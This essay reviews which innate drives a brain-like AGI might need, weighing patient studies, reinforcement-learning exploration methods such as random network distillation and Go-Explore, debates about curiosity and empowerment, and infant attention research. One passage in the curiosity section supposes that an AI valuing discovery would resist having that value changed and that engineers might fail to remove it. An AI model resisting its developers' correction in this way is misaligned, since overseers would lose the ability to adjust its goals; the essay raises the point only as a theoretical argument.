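Laplane, Baulac and colleagues (1984) described three patients in *Pure Psychic Akinesia with Bilateral Lesions of Basal Ganglia*. All three had damage on both sides of the brain, mainly in the globus pallidus, which helps turn the choice of an action into movement. They could move almost normally and had normal intelligence. Left alone, they did almost nothing, but they could respond when someone asked them a question or told them to do something. Neurologists now call this condition auto-activation deficit, and patients with it often say their minds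 are empty. A closely related description is called athymhormia.

In *Disconnecting Force from Money*, Schmidt and colleagues (2008) tested one possible explanation, that these patients no longer care about rewards. They compared 13 people with auto-activation deficit to 13 with unmedicated Parkinson's disease. When an experimenter told them how hard to squeeze a handgrip, both groups did equally well. In another task, the amount of money on offer varied, and a harder squeeze earned more of it. The patients with Parkinson's disease squeezed harder for larger sums, while those with auto-activation deficit squeezed about as hard for small sums as for large ones. Yet their skin responded to larger sums as much as the other group's did, so their bodies still registered the value of the money.

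Restoring a person's response to reward can bring back lost behaviour. *Dopamine Reverses Reward Insensitivity in Apathy Following Globus Pallidus Lesions* (Adam, Leff and colleagues, 2013) describes a man known as KD, who had become severely apathetic after strokes on both sides of the brain. A drug that imitates dopamine, a chemical messenger important for reward and movement, made him more responsive to rewards in laboratory games. He also became more sociable and found a job. He is only one patient, but his quick recovery suggests that he had kept his knowledge and abilities while he was apathetic.

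Akinetic mutism is more extreme. People with this condition are awake and may follow others with their eyes, but they hardly move or speak. Antonio Damasio, a neurologist, and Gary Van Hoesen described a woman who fell into this state after a stroke in the middle of her frontal lobe. After she recovered, she said that she had not been distressed and had simply had nothing to say. It is difficult to tell how much intellect such people retain, because they don't respond to test questions. Some patients recover their abilities, which suggests that these survived, but others have damage that also affects memory or alertness.

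These patients suggest that an agent needs more than drives. It also needs a way to turn the expected value of any outcome into effort. This capacity is part of the learning and control system that all the drives act through, rather than another drive like hunger or curiosity. If a designer included every human drive but got this capacity wrong, the machine would do very little. Like the patients, it might answer questions when asked, but it couldn't carry out a project like founding a company.

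All of these patients had decades of learning behind them when they fell ill, so their cases don't show what would happen to a learner that never had this capacity. Some evidence comes from *Dopamine-Deficient Mice Are Severely Hypoactive, Adipsic, and Aphagic* (Zhou and Palmiter, 1995), which describes mice genetically altered so that their dopamine-producing cells couldn't make dopamine. The mice were born alive and ate at first, but within a few weeks they stopped eating and drinking enough to survive. Injections of L-dopa, which the body converts into dopamine, got them moving and eating again. A learner in that condition would gather hardly any experience. But dopamine also controls movement, so it is harder to tell in the mice than in the patients whether they lacked motivation or were unable to act.

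### Damasio's patients

Damasio is better known for a group of patients who were active but chose badly. The first was EVR, an accountant whom he described with Paul Eslinger in *Severe Disturbance of Higher Cognition After Bilateral Frontal Lobe Ablation* (1985). At 35, EVR had surgery to remove a tumour and lost much of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex on both sides. His IQ afterwards was in the superior range, but he lost one job after another, went bankrupt in a business his family had warned him about, and divorced twice. He could take hours to choose a restaurant, comparing the menus, seating and atmosphere.

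When Jeffrey Saver and Damasio gave the patient imaginary social dilemmas in 1991, he thought of as many solutions as healthy people did and predicted the consequences just as well, so his problem wasn't a lack of knowledge. But after listing the options, he remarked that he still wouldn't know what to do.

Damasio explains this with the somatic marker hypothesis. When a healthy person considers an option that has turned out badly before, the brain partly reactivates the bodily feeling that came with the bad result, which steers the person away before any careful calculation. EVR could list the consequences of each option but had no such feelings to rank them.

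The main evidence came from the Iowa gambling task, in which players choose cards from four decks. Two bad decks pay $100 a card but carry such large penalties that ten cards lose a net $250, while two good decks pay $50 a card and gain a net $250 over ten cards. Healthy players gradually move to the good decks. Antoine Bechara, Damasio and their colleagues reported in 1997 that these players began to avoid the bad decks, and to sweat when about to choose from one, before they could explain what was wrong with those decks. Patients with ventromedial damage didn't develop the sweat response and kept choosing from the bad decks.

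Tiago Maia and James McClelland challenged this in *A Reexamination of the Evidence for the Somatic Marker Hypothesis* (2004). When they questioned players more carefully during the game, those who chose well usually already knew which decks were better. Bodily feelings might still help, but the game was no longer evidence that people need them to choose well before they know why. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah suggested that the patients lost for a simpler reason. The bad decks in the original game start with a run of wins, so players have to reverse a preference they have just learned. When Fellows and Farah rearranged the cards so that the penalties came early, patients with ventromedial damage played about as well as healthy people. The hypothesis also doesn't easily explain why people with pure autonomic failure, a disease that leaves the nervous system unable to produce normal bodily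 responses, can do well at the game.

The criticism weakens Damasio's explanation, but the contrast between EVR's test scores and his life remains. People often cite his case to show that intelligence requires emotion, and some go too far by concluding that an AGI would need human feelings. EVR's damage was in the cortex, outside Byrnes's Steering Subsystem, and nothing suggests that he stopped feeling hunger or pain. He seems to have lost part of the ability to attach values to complicated options and act on them. An AGI would need some way of doing that, but the values could come from a reward function with no sympathy or fear in it. His case is also a reason not to judge an AGI by examinations, since he would have done very well on them and still couldn't run a business.

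### The cases side by side

The ratings below concern whether a learner could become generally intelligent without the drive, given human teachers and a human's other drives.

| Case | Drive affected | Ability kept | Strength of the inference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychopathy | Sympathy and guilt, much weaker than usual; perhaps also the response to punishment | Intelligence close to average, with many high scorers; planning somewhat worse, mainly in impulsive people | Strong that normal levels are unnecessary; moderate for complete absence |
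| SM, BG and her twin | Fear of outside threats, nearly absent; panic at suffocation remains | Low-average intelligence in SM, average in BG | Moderate for that kind of fear, since the damage may have come after early childhood; none for fear as a whole |
| Congenital insensitivity to pain | Pain, absent from birth | Apparently normal intelligence in the SCN9A families; university study in Miss C. | Strong for intelligence; survival depends on other protection |
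| Autism | Varies, and researchers dispute whether any social drive is missing | From severe disability to scientific brilliance | Weak for any one drive; strong that typical social behaviour is unnecessary |
| Schizophrenia | Varies; usually begins after childhood | Lower on average, with wide variation | Very weak |
| Auto-activation deficit | No single drive; reward no longer produces effort | Normal test performance when someone prompts the patient | Strong that adults need this capacity to act unprompted; moderate that a new learner needs it |
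| Akinetic mutism | Nearly all self-started action | Often impossible to test until the patient recovers | Weak on its own; consistent with auto-activation deficit |
| Damasio's patients | No clear loss of an innate drive; trouble valuing options | High IQ and good answers to imaginary problems | Strong that tests can miss poor judgement; weak that any human emotion is essential |

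## Curiosity: essential drive or replaceable method

None of the clinical cases involves a person who never had curiosity. SM, who had lost nearly all her fear, said she handled the snake because she was curious. The patients who hardly act had been learning for decades before they fell ill. So a designer can't use these cases to argue that intelligence can develop without curiosity, and most of the evidence has to come from machines.

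### When the reward hardly ever comes

A reinforcement learner has to come across a reward before it can learn from it. Suppose the only reward lies at the end of 20 correct moves in a row, with four options at each step. An agent that moves at random will get there about once in 4²⁰ attempts, or once in 1.1 trillion. Every other attempt earns zero, whether it went wrong at the first move or the last, so the agent gets no signal that it was getting close. Researchers call this the sparse-reward problem. It is less severe for AlphaZero because every game of chess ends, and even clumsy play produces some wins and losses to learn from.

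A common solution is to add a second reward that comes more often:

total reward = task reward + β × curiosity reward

curiosity reward = (what the agent predicted − what it observed)²

If an observation contains many numbers, their squared errors are added. The number β sets how much curiosity counts compared with the task. When the agent enters a room it has never seen, it predicts badly and gets a large reward. As it learns what the room is like, the reward shrinks, and the agent does better to go somewhere else.

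Most modern learning systems adjust themselves to reduce their prediction errors, which is easy to confuse with curiosity but doesn't by itself give them a reason to look for surprises. Byrnes distinguishes this kind of learning from a motive to reduce prediction error, which would affect decisions. An agent with only that motive would prefer to stay in a dark room where nothing happens. People don't spend all day in dark rooms, but they do dislike being confused, so Byrnes leaves open whether they have such a motive alongside their taste for novelty.

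A reader asked Byrnes whether curiosity might come from the organisation of the cortex instead of from the Steering Subsystem. He replied that cortical signals certainly feed into the brain's reward calculation, and that it is a little arbitrary which side of that connection to credit with curiosity. A designer has to build both sides anyway, because the learning part has to output a measure of its error and something has to turn that measure into a reward.

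### Montezuma's Revenge

The most famous test of artificial curiosity is Montezuma's Revenge, a 1984 video game about an explorer in an underground temple. To reach the first key, which is worth 100 points, the player has to climb down ladders, swing across on a rope, jump over a rolling skull and climb up again. Many mistakes are fatal, and nothing before the key scores any points. In 2015 DeepMind published an agent that learned dozens of Atari games from the screen and the score. It played many of them as well as a professional games tester, but it scored zero at Montezuma's Revenge.

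That agent explored by occasionally pressing a random button, a method called epsilon-greedy. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) replaced this with a curiosity reward that is simple to compute. The method uses two neural networks. One has random connections that never change, and it converts each screen into a list of arbitrary numbers. The other learns to predict those numbers. Its predictions become accurate for screens like those it has trained on but stay inaccurate for unfamiliar ones, so its squared error measures novelty. The agent receives this error as a bonus added to the game score.

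With this bonus, the agent beat the average human player and occasionally finished the first level. As far as Burda and colleagues knew, no earlier method had beaten the average human player without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state.

| Player | How it explores | Typical score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepMind's agent (2015) | Random button presses | 0 |
| Average human | | About 4,750 |
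| Random network distillation (2018) | Reward for unfamiliar screens | About 8,000 |
| Go-Explore (2019) | Returning to stored states | More than 43,000 |

Such scores also depend on the learning agent that receives the bonus. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) added several curiosity bonuses to the same agent, Rainbow, and averaged five runs for each. Rainbow did poorly when it explored by pressing random buttons. With the bonuses it consistently reached 2,500 points, and with an older bonus based on estimates of how often the agent had seen similar screens, it reached 5,000. All the bonuses did better than originally reported, mostly because Rainbow was a better learner than the agents used in the earlier experiments. Random network distillation had no clear advantage, though it ran without some of the extra techniques that had helped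 it in its original experiment. In games where random button presses explore well enough, a bonus can lower the score.

It is also unclear how far the method extends beyond such games. According to *HAC Explore* (2021), nobody had shown that random network distillation helps agents explore over long distances when their actions are continuous, like the movements of a robot's arm.

Go-Explore, which Adrien Ecoffet and his colleagues developed at Uber, is harder to reconcile with the view that curiosity is essential. It keeps an archive of the situations it has reached, treating screens as the same if they look alike when shrunk to a coarse image. It picks one of these situations, favoring those it has seldom visited, and restores the game to that point. Then it presses buttons at random and adds anything new to the archive. Once it has found a high-scoring route, a neural network learns to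 follow it reliably. A version given some knowledge about the game, such as which room the explorer was in, averaged more than 650,000 points.

Go-Explore favours novelty through its rule for choosing which situations to return to, not through its reward function. If a curiosity drive is an innate reward, as Byrnes defines it, Go-Explore succeeded without one. This counterexample is weaker than it looks because the original version relied on restoring a saved game, and nobody can restore a laboratory or a company to an earlier state. A later version could return to earlier situations by playing through the game, which makes the idea more plausible outside a simulator, but it still had far more attempts than a person gets in a lifetime.

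### The noisy screen

An agent that gets a reward for being surprised can become stuck on something that will always surprise it. Imagine a screen that shows the results of fair coin flips, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. If the agent predicts some number p every time, its average squared error is

½(1 − p)² + ½p² = 0.25 + (p − 0.5)²

The best prediction for a fair coin is 0.5. The squared error is then 0.25 on every flip and never falls, because there is nothing more to learn. Suppose the agent, whose reward equals its error, could instead work on a puzzle where the error starts at 0.25 and halves with each visit. The total reward from the puzzle would never exceed 0.5, which the coin gives in two flips. After 1,000 flips, the coin has given a total reward of 250. The agent will therefore learn whatever else is nearby and then keep watching the coin.

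In 2018, researchers put a television in a virtual maze and let an agent switch it to random channels. The agent took much longer to learn to reach its goal.

Random network distillation works well on the coin. There are only two images, and the fixed network always gives the same numbers for a given image, so the bonus disappears once the other network has learned both sets of numbers. Static on a television is harder because each frame is a new image, so the bonus may take a very long time to fade.

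Another remedy is to reward improvement. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, credits this idea to earlier work on "learning progress", in which an agent seeks out situations where it expects its error to fall. Such an agent gets no reward from the coin, because its error stays at 0.25, but the puzzle is rewarding until the agent has solved it. But errors in predicting raw images or sounds fluctuate so much that real improvement is hard to measure. Some researchers have tried to get around this by having the agent predict actions instead.

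So a designer who decides that an AGI needs curiosity still has to choose what to reward, and a bad choice could be worse than no curiosity. Even the better reward formulas might leave an agent absorbed in learnable but useless patterns, so Byrnes would add a drive to attend to people.

### Empowerment

Cannell prefers a different formula, at least for learning to act. Alexander Klyubin and his colleagues introduced empowerment in 2005 as a measure of an agent's control over its future. They borrowed the mathematics from communications engineering, treating the world as a cable with the agent's actions going in at one end and its later observations coming out at the other:

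empowerment = the maximum of I(A; S), over all ways of choosing A

- A is the agent's next action or sequence of actions.
- S is what the agent observes afterwards.
- I(A; S) is the mutual information between them: the number of bits that an observer could learn about A by looking at S.
- The maximum is the channel capacity, the most information that the agent's actions could carry into its later observations.

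When nothing is random, this reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes the agent can bring about. Suppose the agent is on a large grid, observes its own position, and can stay where it is or move one cell up, down, left or right.

| Starting cell | Cells in reach after one step | Empowerment | Cells in reach after two steps | Empowerment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
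| In the open | 5 | 2.32 bits | 13 | 3.70 bits |
| Against a wall | 4 | 2.00 bits | 9 | 3.17 bits |
| In a corner | 3 | 1.58 bits | 6 | 2.58 bits |

An agent that seeks empowerment will leave the corner and move into open space. It will also ignore the coin on the screen, which adds zero bits of empowerment because the agent's actions don't affect how it lands. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Cannell lists experiments in which agents driven by approximations of empowerment learned to use keys, open doors, escape predators and walk.

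Empowerment also has a flaw. A mirror gives an agent enormous control over what it sees, since every movement it makes appears in the glass. In a text-based world, a command that repeats the agent's words does the same. Cannell solves this by measuring the agent's influence on the state of the world instead of on its observations, which requires the agent to have a good model of the world.

In an exchange with Byrnes, Cannell claimed that motivation of this general kind, in which he includes curiosity and empowerment, is necessary and sufficient for creating a powerful agent. He pointed out that rewards such as a game's score barely work even in some Atari games, and that complex environments are harder. He argued that drives such as hunger and thirst can't train a brain either, because they switch off once satisfied. By "sufficient" he meant only that the agent would be powerful. He thinks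 building one with no other motive would be a mistake, because nothing would make it care about people. He also wasn't sure which formula best describes human learning, and mentioned Atari and Minecraft data that fit a drive for information better than a drive for empowerment.

Go-Explore counts against the claim that such a drive is necessary, unless one stretches the term to cover any method of exploring. The evidence that it is sufficient comes from small worlds, and Cannell acknowledges that many of those experiments gave the agent a model of how its world works. A commenter on his essay described an experiment in which an AI co-pilot helped a person land a spacecraft in a simple game. When the co-pilot put too much weight on the pilot's empowerment, it kept the craft hovering, because landing would have left the pilot with fewer options. Cannell replied that the game was too short to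 be a fair test, and that with limited fuel and years of exploring to do afterwards, landing safely would keep the most options open. That seems right for this game, but an agent that values only having options never has a reason to give them up for anything else.

Byrnes mainly replies that a designer can leave empowerment out, because a curious agent will discover it. Once the agent knows something about the world, it can see that tools, allies and money help with almost any goal, and it will want them as a means. He also argues in *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety* that an infant couldn't calculate which actions will leave it with the most options. Cannell answers that the infant's brain does use learning signals of this kind, along with the value of information. Elsewhere he says the brain has to use approximations that need little computation.

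Cannell's essay contains the best reason to put curiosity first. He argues that an untrained agent can't yet predict the results of its actions, so it must explore before it can steer toward empowerment, which makes curiosity a subgoal of empowerment. But an agent that can't predict anything can't work out that exploring serves empowerment either. Byrnes made a similar objection in the comments, that people and animals act out of curiosity long before they can know it will pay off. Cannell said he hadn't meant that they reason their way to it, since evolution built the approximations in. On that reading, both men put curiosity in the reward function, but they disagree about whether empowerment belongs there too.

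### Calculating what information is worth

In *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that an advanced AI doesn't need a curiosity drive. They accept that anything capable has to investigate what it doesn't understand, but say a mind could do this without delighting in discovery. It could instead estimate the value of information, meaning how much better its decisions would be if it knew more.

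Suppose a robot notices an odd patch of soil. Digging it up costs 5, and there is a 1% chance of finding something worth 1,000. (These numbers are invented.)

expected gain = 0.01 × 1,000 − 5 = 5

The robot should dig, and it doesn't have to feel anything about soil. If the chance were below 0.5%, it should walk on.

One objection to treating curiosity as replaceable is that it brings benefits nobody could have calculated in advance. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people can think of such cases only because they already have a sense of what is worth investigating. People are very curious about a strange squawk from the bathroom, slightly curious about a discoloured patch of ground, and not at all curious when they find their hand still attached to their wrist in the morning. Evolution produced these instincts by trial and error. Another kind of mind could notice from the record that odd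 things sometimes turn out to be valuable for unforeseen reasons, adopt a policy of spending some time on them, and improve that policy faster than evolution can. Human curiosity is sometimes a poor guide, since people enjoyed stories about Thor's anger for centuries and students now find the mathematics of lightning dull.

They treat boredom the same way. Suppose an agent has a limited time to pull levers that pay different amounts. It should try some of them, estimate how much the payouts vary, and then keep pulling the best one until time runs out. It will stop exploring when it no longer expects exploration to increase its total payout, even if a person would find pulling the same lever tedious.

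Soares made part of this argument earlier, in *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*. He thinks people confuse curiosity as something to value for its own sake, curiosity as an evolved drive, and the behaviour that curiosity produces. An AI probably needs the behaviour, but that doesn't mean it will have the drive or share the human love of discovery.

Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence will most likely investigate things by cold calculation, but they don't claim that every AI will. They allow that real systems may end up using a method that resembles neither human curiosity nor explicit calculation.

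### What a beginner can't calculate

The weak point in the robot's calculation is the 1%. A robot that has dug up 300 unusual patches and found something in three of them has good grounds for that figure, but one that has just been switched on has never dug a hole. It doesn't know what is valuable, or that things can be underground.

Suppose an agent puts the chance of a find worth 1,000 at 0.1% per hole, and digging each hole subtracts 5 from its reward. Its expected gain is 0.001 × 1,000 − 5 = −4, so it doesn't dig and never learns that the true chance is 1%. A curiosity reward of 5 for looking at something unfamiliar would raise the expected gain to +1, so the agent would dig. After a few hundred holes, it would have a decent estimate of the chance and would keep digging without the curiosity reward.

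This adds numbers to Byrnes's bootstrapping argument that a learner needs curiosity early in training but can probably do without it later. One commenter on Soares's post raised the same objection, agreeing that a superintelligence can act curious by planning but asking, "how do you get there?"

Instead of rewarding novelty, the designer could start the robot off with optimistic beliefs, which would make it explore without a curiosity drive. If it begins by considering every chance of success from 0 to 100% equally likely, then after n empty holes it will estimate the chance for the next one as 1/(n + 2). It will keep digging until it has dug about 200 empty holes, when the estimate falls to 0.5%. If the true chance is 1%, it is about 86% likely to have found something by then. But the robot must already know what digging is and what would count as a find, and a system that starts from nothing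 wouldn't know either of these things.

Another commenter on Soares's post suggests that machines can spread exploration over many copies. An animal has one life in which to learn, while a thousand copies of a neural network can pool their experience. Each copy could commit fanatically to one theory of the world until it succeeds or fails, and the shared system would learn from all of them without any single copy being curious. The commenter adds that people have already explored a great deal, and that a machine could learn from the recordings. Language models do this, but a learner that doesn't yet understand any recording can't.

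The commenter also says that random exploration works surprisingly well for artificial agents. It does in many games, but it failed at Montezuma's Revenge. Even a million copies moving at random would need about a million attempts each to get through the 20-move sequence. Copies that each pursue a different theory would do better, provided something generates good theories for them.

Byrnes and *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* can therefore both be right. Yudkowsky and Soares ask whether a superintelligence would need the emotion of curiosity or add it to itself. They answer no, and Byrnes would agree. But he asks what a learner needs at the beginning, which they say little about. A learner that starts from nothing needs something that makes it explore before it can tell whether exploring is useful. A curiosity reward is the best candidate for a single brain-like learner, though a search procedure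 or a well-chosen set of starting beliefs might work instead.

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI that starts out curious might replace its curiosity with something more efficient, but their own reasoning gives some grounds for doubt. They argue that an AI that wants only titanium cubes would refuse to become one that wants happiness, because that would lead to fewer cubes. By the same logic, an AI that had come to value discovery for its own sake would have a reason to keep valuing it. Engineers might not be able to end its curiosity by removing the reward either, at least not quickly. Like the rats that still feared a harmless light, a machine might go on enjoying puzzles after losing the reward that first made them enjoyable.

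### Curiosity in children and adults

People learn more about things that surprise them, starting in infancy. Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson reported in 2015 that 11-month-old babies learned a new fact about a toy more readily after it had seemed to pass through a solid wall. The babies also chose to explore that toy, and often banged it on the table as if to test whether it was solid. In a 2014 experiment by Matthias Gruber and his colleagues, adults remembered about 71% of the answers to trivia questions that had made them curious and about 54% of the others. They were also slightly better at recognising unrelated faces they had seen while waiting for an answer they wanted.

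Children seem to prefer difficulty when they are free to choose. Gershman describes experiments by Junyi Chu and Laura Schulz with four- and five-year-olds. In one, most children told to fetch a pencil from a wall took one within easy reach, but children invited to play a game to get the pencil preferred those they had to jump for. In another, a box of stickers lay at the end of a spiral path marked on the floor. Children told to get the stickers walked straight to the box, while most of those who were playing followed the spiral. Gershman interprets jumping and spiral-walking as ways for children to learn more about what they can do, because the results are less predictable. Other studies he cites found that people choose tasks on which they are improving and avoid those that are too easy or too hard.

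None of this distinguishes a drive from a good calculation, because people might seek information when they have learned that it is useful. Cases where the information is useless are better evidence. In a 1974 experiment, pigeons could choose an option that always led to food or one that led to food half the time. With the uncertain option, a green or red light told them in advance whether the food was coming. They chose the uncertain option, giving up half their food for information they couldn't act on. When the colors didn't predict food, they strongly preferred the certain option. The calculated value of the information from the lights would be zero, since no decision depended on it. Cannell also cites a study in which people risked electric shocks to satisfy their curiosity.

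These findings make it likely that people and other animals have an innate drive for information that helps them learn, but they don't show that the drive is essential. To show that, researchers would need to compare ordinary children with children who had never been curious. Even if such children exist, researchers would have difficulty distinguishing the effects of a lack of curiosity from those of other things that can hold back a child's learning.

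### Agents that choose their own goals

Gershman's paper is about the related ability to invent goals that don't seem to be tied to any reward, such as visiting 46,495 pubs to set a world record, and then pursue them efficiently. He wants a rule that would let an agent set its own goals. He calls this a subjective function because it depends on the agent's state as well as the world's.

In his model, the agent picks a goal and gets a reward of 1 whenever it is in the goal state. It keeps an estimate, V̂, of how much reward it can expect from its present situation, counting later rewards for less. At each step it compares what happened with what it expected:

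prediction error = reward now + γ × (estimate for the next state) − (estimate for this state)

Here γ is a number below 1 that discounts the future. Gershman proposes that the agent choose goals by the total prediction error it can expect to receive, with later errors discounted in the same way. If the estimates stay fixed while the agent adds up the errors, each estimate along the way appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and they cancel. What remains is

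U = V − V̂

where V is the reward that the agent would really get on average and V̂ is what it expected at the start. The agent prefers goals that will turn out better than it thinks.

The numbers below are invented to show how this works.

| Goal | V | V̂ | U |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finish a maze it has mastered | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Finish a maze far beyond its ability | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Finish a maze it is beginning to solve | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
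| See a coin land heads | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The agent picks the maze it is beginning to solve. Once it has mastered that maze, it loses interest and looks for another. Unlike an agent rewarded for any surprise, it doesn't waste time on the coin, and it avoids unpleasant surprises. It also can't keep U high by rating everything as wonderful, because it would soon expect those ratings and U would fall to zero.

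The agent can't look up V, since if it knew V it would correct its estimate. It has to learn which goals tend to produce good surprises, and a complete beginner has no experience of that. It might have to reach a few easy goals by chance first.

Gershman also considers a mixture, αV + (1 − α)U, where α is between 0 and 1. With α at 0.1, the half-learned maze scores 0.42 and the mastered one 0.09, so the agent keeps learning. When nothing is left to learn, every U is zero and the agent picks whatever has the highest V. Such a drive would lose its influence as the agent matured, without an engineer having to decide when to switch it off. Because someone else has to supply the rule the agent uses to choose its own goals, that rule is a candidate for the designer's list of drives.

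U is negative when the agent is too optimistic about something, so the agent will tend to avoid finding out the truth. Gershman counts this in favour of his theory as an account of people, since those at risk of Huntington's disease, for example, tend to underestimate their risk and avoid genetic testing. But it would be a serious fault in a machine meant to do science, because the machine would have a motive to put off the experiment most likely to prove its favourite theory wrong. Gershman says that the framework isn't yet a practical algorithm, and that nobody knows how well it would work with a vast number of possible goals.

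## Social drives and attention to other people

A curious agent could spend its whole life learning things that are no use to anyone. Byrnes's example is Rule 110, a tiny program that keeps rewriting a row of zeros and ones. At each step, a cell becomes 0 if it and its right-hand neighbour are both 0, or if it and both its neighbours are 1. Otherwise it becomes 1. Starting from a single 1, the pattern grows leftwards: 1, then 11, 111, 1101, 11111 and 110001. Later rows contain shapes that drift, collide and turn into other shapes. Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110, given the right starting row, can carry out any computation an ordinary computer can. No method can therefore answer every question about where its patterns lead, so an agent studying them would never run out of things to learn.

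Rewarding improvement instead of surprise solves the coin-flip problem but not this one, since the agent really would keep improving. It could even run the rule in its head and ignore the physical world altogether. Clouds and the colours of pebbles might absorb it in the same way.

Byrnes therefore proposes a second drive that may be essential, a drive to pay attention to people and their language. He told Cannell that the simplest reward function he could think of for a powerful AGI consisted of this drive and curiosity. This drive is separate from sympathy, guilt and pride, since an agent could find speech fascinating without caring whether the speaker was in pain.

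The Rule 110 argument shows only that a curious agent could become absorbed in rows of digits. An agent that attends to whatever it is learning about fastest might find people more rewarding.

### Cannell's reply

Cannell suggests that many of the brain's innate detectors may be vestigial. Babies spend much of their time near people who are talking, and he argues that any competent learner would form a model of speech from what it hears, as machine-learning systems do. A brainstem circuit for speech might speed this up a little, but he thinks it can't be necessary.

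Cannell thinks empowerment, the drive for control, explains the rest. Once a baby can recognise speech, this drive will lead her to learn to produce it, because moving her larynx changes what she hears. Later it makes her try to influence people, which he considers so difficult that it accounts for much of what she learns afterwards. His preferred version of empowerment, which measures influence on the world, would also avoid the Rule 110 trap, since running the rule in one's head changes nothing in the outside world.

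The claim about speech has some support. Linguists at the University of Hong Kong describe an experiment by Zheng, Tan and Do (2026) with three kinds of neural network. To simulate hearing before birth, the researchers trained some networks on only the low frequencies of speech, roughly what reaches a fetus, and others on only the high frequencies. They then trained all the networks on normal speech. The networks that started with low frequencies learned speech sounds faster and better. So a general learner can pick up speech sounds from listening, and the order of its experience matters.

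But the networks couldn't choose what to listen to. A baby has little choice either, because adults decide where she goes and talk to her. An AGI that picks its own input from a large simulated world or the whole internet could ignore people for years. Byrnes's drive would matter most for a learner with that much freedom. If a developer instead showed the young system mostly people talking and doing things, it might not need the drive.

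### What newborns look at and listen to

In 1975 Carolyn Goren and her colleagues moved simple pictures in front of babies, typically nine minutes old. The babies turned their heads and eyes further to follow a face than a scrambled one. *Face detection mechanisms* reports similar preferences in newly hatched chicks and tortoises that had never seen a face, which is hard to explain by learning. The detector seems to be crude. *The Evolution of Social Orienting* tested chicks and human newborns with the same pictures and reports that the preference isn't limited to faces of the animal's own species.

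John Morton and Mark Johnson proposed in 1991 that babies have two systems for faces. The first, Conspec, is an innate detector below the cortex that responds to the rough layout of a face. The second, Conlern, is in the cortex and learns to recognise faces because Conspec keeps the baby looking at them. This fits Byrnes's theory closely, since each of his two parts of the brain contains one of the systems. It also fits the unusual development of babies' preference for faces. *Development of Attention to Faces during the First 3 Years* found that newborns prefer pictures of faces, that most studies of babies between one and three months find no preference, and that it returns consistently after three and a half months. Conspec may lose its influence before Conlern can take over, although babies of that age are also hard to test.

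Some psychologists doubt that newborns have a face detector. *Face Processing in Early Development* describes experiments in which newborns preferred any pattern with more elements in its upper half, whether or not it looked like a face. Faces have two eyes above one mouth, so a general preference for top-heavy patterns would be enough to make newborns look at them. *The Development of Attentional Biases for Faces in Infancy* reports that this preference is gone by three months, while babies still prefer real faces in some experiments. The dispute matters little to a designer, because a preference for top-heavy patterns would also make a baby look at her parents, and it would be even easier to program.

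The evidence on speech is similar but weaker, because babies can hear before they are born. Athena Vouloumanos and Janet Werker found in 2007 that babies a few days old sucked harder on a dummy to hear speech than to hear artificial sounds with similar pitch and timing. They and other colleagues later found that newborns liked rhesus monkey calls as much as speech, and that only three-month-olds preferred speech. This could mean that babies start with a crude detector for voices and refine it by listening. But newborns have more experience with voices than chicks have with faces. They already prefer their own mother's voice, which they can only have learned.

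People can certainly manage without one of the two detectors. Children born blind never see a face, yet they learn to talk. Deaf children whose parents sign learn sign language at about the age when other children learn to speak. These children may well have a normal face or speech detector in the brainstem, but a detector that never receives a signal can't direct their attention. Since the two detectors can probably stand in for each other, we can't conclude from these children that a learner could do without both. Nor can we conclude it from Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing to an illness at 19 months, after she had started to pick up words.

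It is also unclear whether these mechanisms are strictly drives. Byrnes describes the human brainstem as forcing attention onto faces and voices. If the brainstem just turns the eyes, that is a reflex and needn't appear in the reward function. The newborns worked to hear speech by sucking harder, which suggests that babies also find speech rewarding. A designer could use a reward, a reflex or both.

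### Attention as the source of language

In *An attentional-bias account of language emergence* (2026), the linguist Brett Reynolds argues that attention explains why only humans develop language. He thinks babies start out treating an event as reliable evidence when someone addresses them with eye contact and the rhythmic, sing-song speech that adults use with infants. General learning is then enough for them to acquire language, without any machinery that evolved specially for grammar. He compares this to blind people learning to find their way by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes. Echolocation is a complicated skill, but nobody thinks the human brain evolved for it.

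If Reynolds is right, a brain-like AGI would need something like this bias, or a substitute for it, to learn language as children do. Byrnes now cites Reynolds in support of his own second candidate, though the support isn't fully independent, since Reynolds also cites Byrnes. The paper also proposes tests of the theory but doesn't report results from them. Two of the tests would study newborns, one looking at their preferences and the other at their brain activity. The third, a computer simulation, would be the most useful to a designer. It would vary how much weight the learner gives to each kind of event, which could show whether language still emerges without the bias.

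*What enables human language* (Arnon, Carmel and colleagues, 2025) presents language as the result of several capacities that came together, each with its own evolutionary history. On that view, a developer could perfectly copy the human bias toward attending to other people and still leave out something language needs, which might be a learning ability rather than a drive.

### Mandarin from a person and from a screen

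Babies under six months can hear the differences between speech sounds in foreign languages, and they lose much of this ability by their first birthday. Kuhl, Tsao and Liu (2003), in *Foreign-language experience in infancy*, tried to reverse the loss. They recruited 32 nine-month-old American babies from English-only homes. Half attended 12 sessions of 25 minutes each, in which native Mandarin speakers read to them and played with toys. The other half had the same sessions in English.

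Afterwards, each baby heard one Mandarin syllable over and over and had to turn her head when it changed to a similar one. Guessing would give 50% correct. The 10 babies who completed the Mandarin sessions and the test scored 65.7%, and the 11 who completed the English sessions and the test scored 56.7%. After five hours of Mandarin, the Mandarin group did about as well as babies in Taiwan who had heard the language all their lives.

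Kuhl and her colleagues then repeated the sessions with 32 more babies, using recordings of the same speakers with the same books and toys. Half of the babies watched a video and half only heard the sound.

| Sessions | Mandarin syllables heard, on average | Attention (1 to 5) | Did they learn? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Live speaker | 33,120 | 3.53 | Yes |
| Video | 49,866 | 2.79 | No |
| Sound only | 49,866 | 1.48 | No |

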